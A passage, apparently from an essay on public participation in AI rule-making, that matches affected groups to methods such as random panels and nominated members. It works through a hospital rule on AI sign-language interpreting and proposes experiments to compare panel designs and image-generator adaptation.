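| Users of a general chatbot | A random panel, plus a survey large enough to report small groups separately | Nobody follows up afterwards |
| Claimants or job applicants whom one body scores | A random panel drawn from that body's own list | The body controls the list |
| Deaf signers and others with their own organisations | Nominees of those organisations, plus a random sample of the wider group | Leaders and members may disagree |
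| Groups whose images or recordings developers lack | Control of data, with money for enforcement | Copies are hard to recall |
| Groups of only a few people | A duty to investigate single complaints | Somebody has to complain |

A mass vote would not be the best method for any group in the table. It might suit a simple question where users have similar stakes, such as which of two retired voices a company should bring back, but a survey would usually be cheaper and more reliable. People who cannot answer questions can't vote or deliberate, so representing them requires observation and carefully chosen proxies.

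Combining methods can offset some of these weaknesses. Suppose a hospital wants a rule on when AI may replace a sign language interpreter. It could draw 40 people at random from all its patients and another 20 from deaf patients who have booked an interpreter. The first group would represent everyone who shares the hospital's budget, and the second would know what a failed conversation with a doctor is like. A deaf people's organisation could nominate two more members, who would present evidence and check a year later whether the hospital had followed the rule.

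The 40 could outvote the 20, so the hospital should report the two groups' votes separately. It could also use the formula from Anthropic's experiment but define the groups in advance instead of having software identify them. If 90% of the general patients and 30% of the deaf patients supported a proposal, it would score 0.27 (0.9 × 0.3) and fail. This comes close to giving each group a veto, which suits a rule about interpreting better than a rule that affects everyone about equally.

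The matching in the table is mostly inference, but researchers could test it. They could give each of twelve draft rules, six for general chatbots and six for AI interpreting, to a random panel, a panel of organisations' nominees and a mixed panel, all the same size. Beforehand, they would search complaint files for failures each draft did not prevent, and keep the list secret. They would then count how many of those failures each panel found, and ask a new sample of affected people which panel's version they preferred.

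If the table is right, the random panels should do about as well as the others on chatbots and clearly worse on interpreting. If they did just as well on both, a standards body could select panels at random instead of deciding which organisations deserve seats.

The photographs need a different test. Researchers could make three versions of one image generator, one adapted using 400 photographs chosen by a project lead, one using 400 chosen by randomly selected members and one using 400 chosen by the developer. Other members would rate the images without knowing which version made them. If they much preferred the members' version to the lead's, the organisation would need to consult more widely before speaking for them.
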